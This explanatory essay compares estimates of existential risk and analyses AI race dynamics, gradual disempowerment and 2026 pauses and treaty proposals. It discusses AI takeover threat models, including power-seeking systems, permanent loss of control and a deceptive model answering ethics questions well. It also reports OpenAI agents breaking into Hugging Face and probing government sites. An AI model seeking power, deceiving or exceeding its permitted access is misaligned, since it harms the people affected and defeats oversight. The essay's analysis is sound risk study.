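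A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. The table shows the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100, which Rose Hadshar published with the institute. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that discussing pathogens might spread dangerous ideas.

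| Danger | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinctions per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 1 in 560 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Other natural events | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 1 in 12 |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 1 in 9 |

The four highest extinction figures for human-caused and natural dangers add up to less than 0.5%, which is less than half the total in the last row. The medians don't have to add up to that total, because the tournament's participants estimated it separately and a different person may be in the middle on each question.

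The experts were more worried. Their median estimates for AI were 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, compared with 8% and 0.55% for nuclear war. Their estimates for all causes combined were 20% and 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree on the ratio between nuclear and natural risks. Hadshar writes that they also agree on how AI compares with these, but Ord thinks AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while by the superforecasters' extinction figures it is about five times as dangerous. They also disagree about engineered pandemics, which Ord puts far above nuclear war and the superforecasters put well below it. Ord's estimates also cover permanent collapse and tyranny, which may explain part of this difference.

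### Why the order depends on how bad the disaster is

Superforecasters think nuclear war is more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe but less likely to cause extinction. Their median estimates imply that about one in six AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. People on remote islands or in well-stocked shelters would probably survive a nuclear war, but an AI system trying to kill everyone could search for them.

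Many forecasters doubted that an AI system would hunt down isolated tribes. Some teams argued that doing so would take a lot of resources and serve no purpose, since such people could neither threaten a powerful AI system nor switch it off. Others replied that the system might kill the tribes unintentionally, for example by changing the climate to suit its machines.

An older survey shows the same effect more sharply. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom questioned participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The table shows the median estimates for four of the dangers by 2100.

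| Danger | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

AI ranks last among the dangers by probability of killing a million people, but first by probability of causing extinction. The participants apparently thought that if a superintelligent AI killed a million people, it would be about as likely as not to kill everyone. This was an informal survey of people who already took such dangers seriously, so the probabilities they gave are weak evidence. Still, the ranking depends on the number of deaths, so a statement such as "AI is a bigger risk than pandemics" has no definite meaning until someone specifies that number.

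### Four months of argument

Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, although the institute offered prizes for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people were carefully updating on evidence. They think participants more likely looked for support for their existing beliefs, which is easier when nobody will find out for decades who was right.

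That delay also makes it hard to reward accuracy, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other participants will say. The superforecasters did better at this than the experts, and within both groups those with the best scores gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts who scored in the top fifth put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. But five people is a tiny sample. The superforecasters' advantage also came entirely from predicting one another, and many of them had been discussing forecasts together for years.

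The two groups disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do, not whether anyone would build it. A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour in general, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so a sixfold gap remained.

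The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously. Half of the experts dropped out. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, included McCluskey's account in a review. Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and the tournament persuaded him to lower it only to 20–25%.

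Participants made these forecasts before the release of ChatGPT. On the forecasting site Metaculus, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. Alexander calculated that the same proportional rise would raise the superforecasters' estimate from about 2% to 5%. But when the institute asked a few of them again in May 2023, most hadn't changed their minds.

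### Three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did.

| Outcome | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by experts |
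|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of the four results favours the experts by between two and four to one. A single mistake about the general speed of AI progress could explain all four, so it would be wrong to multiply the ratios, which would give odds of about 65 to one.

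The experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all the questions, and individuals in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that the present trend would continue. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

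For every danger, forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk by 2100, so checking the short-range forecasts doesn't help us decide which group to believe about extinction. It does give us reason to expect faster AI progress than either group did, but faster progress makes AI more dangerous only if capable AI is dangerous, which is what the groups disagreed about.

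More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Rankings by other methods

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,000 experts how severe various problems would be. Harmful effects of AI ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, and extreme weather ranked first on the ten-year list. The survey measured expected severity, so a problem that is certain to do moderate harm can rank above one with a small chance of killing everyone.

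*Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) combined Metaculus forecasts with guesses about how often each catastrophe would lead to extinction. AI's relative importance was similar to that in Ord's list, while climate change and engineered pathogens each mattered about a third as much as Ord thought.

A 2022 US law required an assessment of catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. In response, Henry Willis and colleagues at the research organisation RAND wrote *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which covered asteroids, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. The report concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, because human activity was increasing the last four dangers. It said that AI could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, make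 other dangers worse, and perhaps lead to people losing control of their future, but it did not rank AI by probability. Omitting that ranking makes the report less useful than Ord's table for setting a budget, but it avoids presenting a guess about AI in the same form as a frequency calculated from asteroid surveys.

### Overlapping dangers

The 8.7% baseline assumed that Ord's dangers are independent. If they overlap, the total risk could be as low as 3.3%, the estimate for the largest single danger, but it can't exceed 9.0%, the sum of all the estimates. Dependence would therefore lower the baseline, as long as each estimate already includes how other dangers make that one worse.

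Estimates of separate dangers may leave out the risk from their combination. Suppose a nuclear war and a severe pandemic each have a 10% chance of happening this century, and humanity would survive either alone but not both. If the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that both happen, and separate estimates of extinction risk from nuclear war and from pandemics could each leave this out. If war also makes a pandemic more likely, the missing risk is larger. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks engineered pathogens could most plausibly cause extinction in combination with other dangers.

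Dangers can also share a cause. Ord guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk this century would disappear if great powers were certain not to fight one another. He put the total risk at one in six, and a tenth of that is more than 1.6%, many times his figure for nuclear war. The difference is so large because rivalry also encourages countries to develop biological weapons and to build AI hastily. A ranking of causes would therefore put great-power war near the top, although it doesn't appear in his table.

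Risks from different causes are hard to add up, however, because they can overlap. Suppose AI alone carries a 5% risk, biotechnology alone 2%, and pathogens that people could design only with AI another 1%. The total is about 8%. Getting rid of AI would remove 6 percentage points of risk, and getting rid of biotechnology would remove 3. Each figure is correct for a decision about that one technology, but they add up to 9 because the shared 1% is counted twice.

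Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war. A person's general outlook may influence all their estimates, so a pessimist's high forecasts for three dangers may not be three independent warnings. Comparing the dangers within one person's list removes some of that influence, but forecasters also rank the dangers differently, as Ord and the superforecasters do with engineered pandemics.

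### Estimating AI risk from similar cases

Forecasters often start with how frequently something has happened in a set of similar cases, called a reference class, and then adjust for the differences. When guessing how long a kitchen renovation will take, for example, it helps to ask how long other people's took. Freitas-Groff tried this for AI more capable than people in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, using several reference classes because no single one fits well. The table shows the results for human extinction over about 50 years.

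| AI as one of these | Measure | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species, such as humans | Share of other species they drove extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products such as cars and drugs | Share with a serious defect | 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Present AI systems | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
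| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff thinks a reasonable starting estimate for extinction by 2070 could range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. His figures for AI gaining control of resources that people now control are higher, averaging 16–26%, because humans have taken land from many more species than they have wiped out.

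The estimate from inventions shows how much depends on the choice of class. No invention has caused human extinction, and the formula Freitas-Groff uses for an event that has never happened in *n* attempts is

probability next time = 0.5 / (*n* + 1)

Counting 81 threatening inventions separately gives an estimate of 0.6%, while grouping them into seven broad categories gives about 6% from the same evidence. The list may also be biased in the same way as humanity's long record of survival.

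Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. Someone who thinks AI will be to humans as humans were to mammoths should be much more worried than someone who sees it as another invention. The classes make it hard to dismiss a risk of around 1% as science fiction, though they don't settle the argument.

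### The case that AI is the largest danger

AI has the highest extinction estimate in Ord's list and in the forecasts of both tournament groups. In the 2008 survey, it tied for first with weapons built by nanotechnology. These people disagree about many other things, so their agreement here is some evidence that AI ranks at or near the top, though it is weaker evidence because later forecasters had read earlier estimates.

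There is also an argument behind the numbers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act with great skill: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
- It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that look attractive to use: 40%.
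- Some of the unsafe ones seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
- The problem grows until people permanently lose control: 40%.
- This is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Readers can replace any number they disagree with. Lowering the third step to 10%, for example, reduces the 5% to 1.3%. However, adding steps to a long chain can lower the result without any new evidence, because people may be reluctant to give any step a very low or very high probability.

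Even people who expect little risk from AI may think it deserves more attention. Hadshar reports that when the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share. But when superforecasters were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the dangers, they put nuclear war first. This suggests they had favored AI because they thought it was neglected, not because they thought it was the most likely catastrophe.

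### The case that AI is overrated beside present dangers

Air pollution already kills about 7.9 million people a year. If AI-caused extinction would kill 8 billion people and every lesser AI catastrophe would kill the minimum of 10% of humanity, the tournament's median forecasts imply about 0.6 million expected deaths a year from AI until 2100 for the superforecasters and about 4 million for the experts. For AI to match air pollution on the experts' forecasts, lesser catastrophes would have to kill about half of humanity on average.

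So a person who cares equally about every death this century, and gives no extra weight to extinction, can reasonably rank air pollution above AI while accepting the experts' forecasts. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a related criticism, that concern for hypothetical future people can distract from disasters already affecting marginalised and indigenous communities. But a ranking by deaths doesn't show where extra money would save the most lives, because that also depends on how much each remedy costs and how much others are already spending.

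Others doubt the argument for AI risk itself. Many versions of it rest on the claim that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replies that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor one leading mathematical model shows this.

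He accepts that training can give AI systems the wrong goals. One system learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. But he expects such mistakes to become less severe as systems learn from a wider range of situations. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer is evidence that the model understands what people want, but it is much weaker evidence of how a more capable system would act when nobody was asking it about ethics, because a dishonest system would give the same answer. Thorstad's stronger point is that those who predict catastrophe need to argue that AI would seek power in this extreme way. If he is right that they haven't, estimates such as 10% lose much of their support, though that wouldn't show that the risk is close to zero.

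### The case against ranking them at all

The evidence for different dangers varies so much that putting them in one table may be misleading. Researchers have records of hundreds of epidemics and models of soot from burning cities, but for AI they have mostly opinions. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that researchers who study extinction always have to deal with events that are extremely rare, unprecedented or interacting with each other. In a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Simon Beard and colleagues found that researchers often kept citing poorly made estimates even when better ones existed.

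Estimates also change with the wording of a question. In a public survey alongside the tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw different examples. Experts are probably less easily influenced, but wording affects their answers too. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something equally bad ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording.

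Long discussion doesn't bring people's estimates much closer either. The Forecasting Research Institute later gathered 22 people with opposing views of AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds, but expected one of the best to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years, over which both gave AI roughly a 30% chance of causing some kind of very bad outcome.

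Such disagreements are at least partly about facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mostly over forecasts and what causes what, rather than over values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Experience with more capable systems could narrow the disagreement about speed, but seeing people recover from some failures will do less to settle whether they could recover from all of them.

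A government ranks dangers when it divides its budget among them, even if it refuses to rank them explicitly. Rough estimates can help where the differences are large enough. Even the sceptical group's 0.12% for AI is 1,200 times Ord's figure for asteroids, so a hundredfold error wouldn't reverse their order. But estimates for engineered pandemics range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30, and those for AI from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5. Because these ranges overlap, a government using them to rank the two dangers would have to decide which forecasters to believe.

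## Competition between AI developers and between states

How dangerous AI becomes depends partly on how carefully people build it. A developer that spends six more months testing a system may lose customers, investors or a military advantage to one that doesn't. If every developer cuts its testing for this reason, they may end up in the same relative positions but with more dangerous systems.

### A model of the race

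*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and µ, so when µ is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

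Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth *se* to it. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = µ/(*en*)

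If this is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams and both µ and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team then has a 25% chance of winning safely. If both had chosen complete safety, each would have had a 50% chance, so this is a collective-action failure.

The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

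| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information about rivals' capabilities all raise the risk in this model. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.3 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the rival could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.2, and would prefer a roughly 20% chance of success to letting the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.3, which is its lead divided by the rival's enmity. Information raises the risk because close races are the most dangerous, and teams that don't know a race is close can't cut safety in response.

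When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks with safety. Adding teams can then make the race slightly safer if skill matters enough, because a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ (the importance of skill) at 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring kinds of research in which taking more risk adds little speed. Keeping capabilities secret could also help, but it would make agreements harder to reach. Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real companies, so the model shows which changes would raise or lower the risk, but not how large the risk is.

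### When safety already pays

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they don't usually skip clinical trials. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggest this is because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it and buy from someone else. Courts can deter a company only if victims can trace the harm to it and it has enough money to pay damages. Regulators need to be able to measure the danger.

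AI often fails these tests. A hospital can't check a neural network's reasoning, which even the developers don't fully understand. The harm may fall on people who never bought the system, such as a defendant whom a biased program rates as likely to reoffend. A company can also move to a country with weaker rules. These incentives should therefore work best for frequent, visible faults, such as a coding assistant deleting its users' files, and worst for rare catastrophes.

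The pressure to hurry may also be weaker than it is in the race model. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being early. AI development may also have no finish line, in which case a company that is far ahead has little to gain by trading safety for more speed.

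Competition between companies is often good for everyone else. A price war hurts the companies but helps their customers, which is why the law forbids price-fixing. A race to the bottom on safety is different if it leaves both the public and the companies worse off. The companies could agree on minimum testing and still compete on price and performance.

Askell and colleagues list conditions that make such an agreement easier: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, large shared losses from a race, little to gain by cheating, and little to lose if someone else cheats. Suppose a company gets 10 if it and its rival both keep an agreement, 9 if it alone cheats, 4 if both cheat, and 2 if only the rival cheats. It should keep the agreement if it thinks the rival is more than 67% likely to do the same. If insurance or early detection meant the company got 3 instead of 2 when only the rival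 cheated, anything above 50% would be enough. One way to provide that kind of assurance is a body like the American nuclear industry's, which inspects its members' plants.

### Dasdan's Tragedy Index

Dasdan argues that cooperation on AI is far harder than cooperation on earlier dangers, and he uses his Tragedy Index to support this. He rates a problem on five conditions, scoring each as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000). The index is the geometric mean of the five scores.

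| Condition | AI | Climate change | Security dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and variety of actors | High | High | Low |
| Harm that each actor's choice does to others | High | High | High |
| Advantage of defecting | Extreme | Medium | High |
| Loss if everyone defects | Extreme | High | High |
| Difficulty of enforcement | Extreme | High | High |
| **Index** | **3,981** | **631** | **398** |

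On the paper's index, AI scores about six times as high as climate change. Nuclear weapons have no score, but the closest case to them, security dilemmas, scores a tenth as high as AI. These scores don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that AI is orders of magnitude harder to coordinate than climate change or nuclear weapons.

Even the factor of six depends on Dasdan's decision to count each grade as ten times the one below, which he acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary. If each grade counted for twice the one below, AI would score only 1.7 times as high as climate change.

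The ranking depends on grades he assigned himself, and AI is the only one of his ten cases with any "extreme" grades, of which it has three. A few companies and two countries lead AI development, so someone could reasonably grade the number of actors as low. Changing the three extreme grades to high as well would give AI a score of 398, the same as security dilemmas and less than climate change. A larger shared loss also raises the score, which is odd because Barrett found that fear of a large enough loss can hold a treaty together.

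Dasdan gives better evidence when he compares AI with arms control. Inspectors can tell power-station fuel from bomb material by how enriched the uranium is, but the same AI model can write business software and help plan an attack. AI also brings profit and prestige, which chemical weapons do not. He is less convincing when he treats the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as confirmation. Countries already at war will build useful weapons quickly, but that shows little about whether companies and states at peace can agree on limits.

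### Developers would suffer too

An AI system that killed everyone would kill its developers, their families and their investors, whereas the makers of leaded petrol passed most of its harm on to other people. Developers therefore arguably have a strong reason to be careful already, which would make the collective-action problem smaller than the comparison with pollution suggests. Askell and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that a company won't treat a disaster as somebody else's problem if it would harm the company or its customers, although the company may still give the disaster too little weight.

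If all developers would rather slow down together than win a dangerous race, they are in a stag hunt, and each will slow down given evidence that the others have.

A developer bears only a tiny part of the harm. If rushing AI development adds one percentage point to the chance of human extinction, it causes 80 million expected deaths, but the person who decides to rush raises their own chance of dying by only one percentage point. Someone who would pay $10 million to avoid that risk might still accept it for $1 billion.

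Fear of a rival can also outweigh fear of disaster. The race model produced a 50% risk even though it assumes that the winner loses everything in a disaster. Suppose a company believes that a rival would succeed safely with probability 90%, and that it could win only by cutting its own chance of safe success to 80%. It would accept the lower chance if its enmity were above about 0.11, even though this doubles the chance of disaster. A company with no enmity would do the same if it thought the rival had only a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

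The people who choose to build AI may also be unusually optimistic, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. Dasdan argues that even the winner of a race would probably end up worse off, but concedes that this argument won't restrain people who dismiss the risk or think they can control it. Some leaders acknowledge the risk. According to Scher and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. He may keep building AI because he thinks his company makes the outcome safer, because he fears losing the race, or both.

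Sharing the risk of a disaster gives developers a reason to be careful. That reason is weakest for disasters that would kill millions of other people but leave the developers alive, and limited liability would then protect most of their owners' wealth. The incentive to avoid extinction is real, but it depends on developers taking the danger seriously and trusting their rivals to do the same.

### A race between the United States and China

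Governments may feel more enmity toward each other than companies do, because losing could mean being dominated by a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three ways a race could hurt the United States: China might win, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of AI altogether.

AI capabilities are hard to measure, so both sides in a crisis might expect to win, which could lead to war. A government might also act early because it feared that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its nuclear submarines. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either government would attack a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research, but they think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

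Some people conclude that the United States should race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the country use some of it for safety when the danger was greatest. The race model supports part of this argument, since the leader is safer when its lead is larger. But the model takes the lead as given, while an American attempt to widen it could make China speed up. Nothing forces a government to use its lead for safety, either. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would share human goals.

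It is also unclear whether China is racing. Neither Chinese nor American AI work is as secret as work on the first nuclear weapons was, and Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a race comes mostly from American companies and commentators. The United States has also let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do. As in any security dilemma, however, the two countries could end up racing because they wrongly believe a race is already under way.

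### Losing influence without a rebellion

Competition could also cause permanent harm even if every AI system obeyed its owner. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. The researchers argue that as AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people.

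The process could begin with ordinary business decisions, as companies replace staff with cheaper AI because their competitors have done so. Wages would then make up less of the economy, and the government would come to depend on taxes from companies that run AI. If the share of tax revenue that workers provide fell from 70% to 10%, a strike by half of them would cost the government 5% of its revenue instead of 35%. The companies could use their greater influence to get rules that favour more automation, which would weaken workers further.

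Governments funded mainly by oil give some idea of what might happen if people became less important to the economy. They need little tax from their citizens, and many are corrupt or repressive. Norway's government is neither, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. Institutions that already work well may therefore survive such a change, though Norway still needs its citizens to run almost everything.

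An optimist can reply that people would still vote and own property, and that AI could help them understand what their governments were doing. But votes are less secure if machines have replaced the officials, police and soldiers who might refuse to help cancel an election. Nobody knows how much of people's current protection comes from their legal rights and how much comes from the need for their work.

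Gradual disempowerment would give people more warning than a sudden loss of control, but it would become harder to correct as people lost power. Obedient AI wouldn't prevent it, because the AI would carry out the decisions that cause it. It is also easy to overlook when comparing dangers, because a forecast that counts only deaths could put the risk at zero.

### What happened in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This fits the race model closely, because the company's caution now depended on its lead, though it would also fit a stag hunt.

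OpenAI's pauses in training are harder to explain as part of a race. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models soon after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. It had no agreement that its rivals would stop too. But OpenAI's own agents had caused the accidents, and more accidents could have brought lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Askell and colleagues describe these incentives, which don't require companies to cooperate.

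On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Employees also backed slower progress in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". We would expect players in a stag hunt to make such offers and matching promises, but accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than a long pause, so the promises are weak evidence that either company would give up much speed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down, and President Trump said that a smart president was all the control AI needed.

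Anthropic gave up more in November, when it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no accident had prompted the delay. He called it very substantial because American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company also moved dozens of engineers from making its models more capable to making them safer, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

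Anthropic postponed training a new AI model. A company that cared only about winning wouldn't do this, although one with a comfortable lead might. Competition still seems to have limited how long Anthropic would wait. It promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. The incentive to skip the wait is strong. A study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that AI help made Anthropic's models improve almost twice as fast.

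Amodei also asked Congress to require risk assessments before training and to let regulators ban models that are too dangerous. "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law," he wrote. A company that wants to slow down but can't trust its rivals would ask for such a law. A leading company might also ask for one if it expected the rules to burden smaller competitors, as Stigler's theory of regulation suggests. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

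On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The pledges in Barrett and Dannenberg's study were also voluntary, and most of the students broke them when they didn't know where the threshold was. The United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Rivals in a full-scale race could still want such a channel, just as the nuclear powers wanted hotlines, so agreeing to one is poor evidence that the two governments are ready to slow down.

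Dasdan predicted that voluntary pauses would either not happen or collapse quickly. He said that a verified pause of at least 12 months by the major developers would prove him wrong. The pauses of 2026 fell far short of that standard, since companies paused separately and only for weeks. But even these short pauses are hard to explain if developers always do best by speeding up. They fit better with the view that companies worry about disaster and will give up some of their lead to avoid it, but won't risk falling behind.

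### Proposals for an international slowdown

A country that paused AI development alone wouldn't gain much time. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

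One proposal is a worldwide agreement, led by the United States and China, that would set limits based on the number of calculations used to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the upper limit would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

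Dasdan considers AI development almost impossible to verify because software is easy to copy and hide. Scher and colleagues reply that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, and intelligence agencies could look for existing ones. Under their proposal, anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a chip common in AI data centres, would have to keep them in a monitored building. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the proposed upper limit on training computation. A secret project would therefore need either a long time or a large building that uses a lot of power, which makes it easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory.

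The limits would weaken as researchers found more efficient methods. If the number of calculations needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, training that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take less than 10²⁴ in just over four years. The proposal therefore also restricts research on better methods, with interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations. This restriction is much harder to enforce, because a researcher can work out an idea with a few colleagues and very little equipment.

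Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would delay useful technology, give up America's lead and expose some secrets to inspectors. They also admit that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it. As with the Montreal Protocol, trade restrictions could help, since a country that stayed outside would have trouble buying chips. But the agreement needs both China and the United States from the start, and neither can easily force the other to join.

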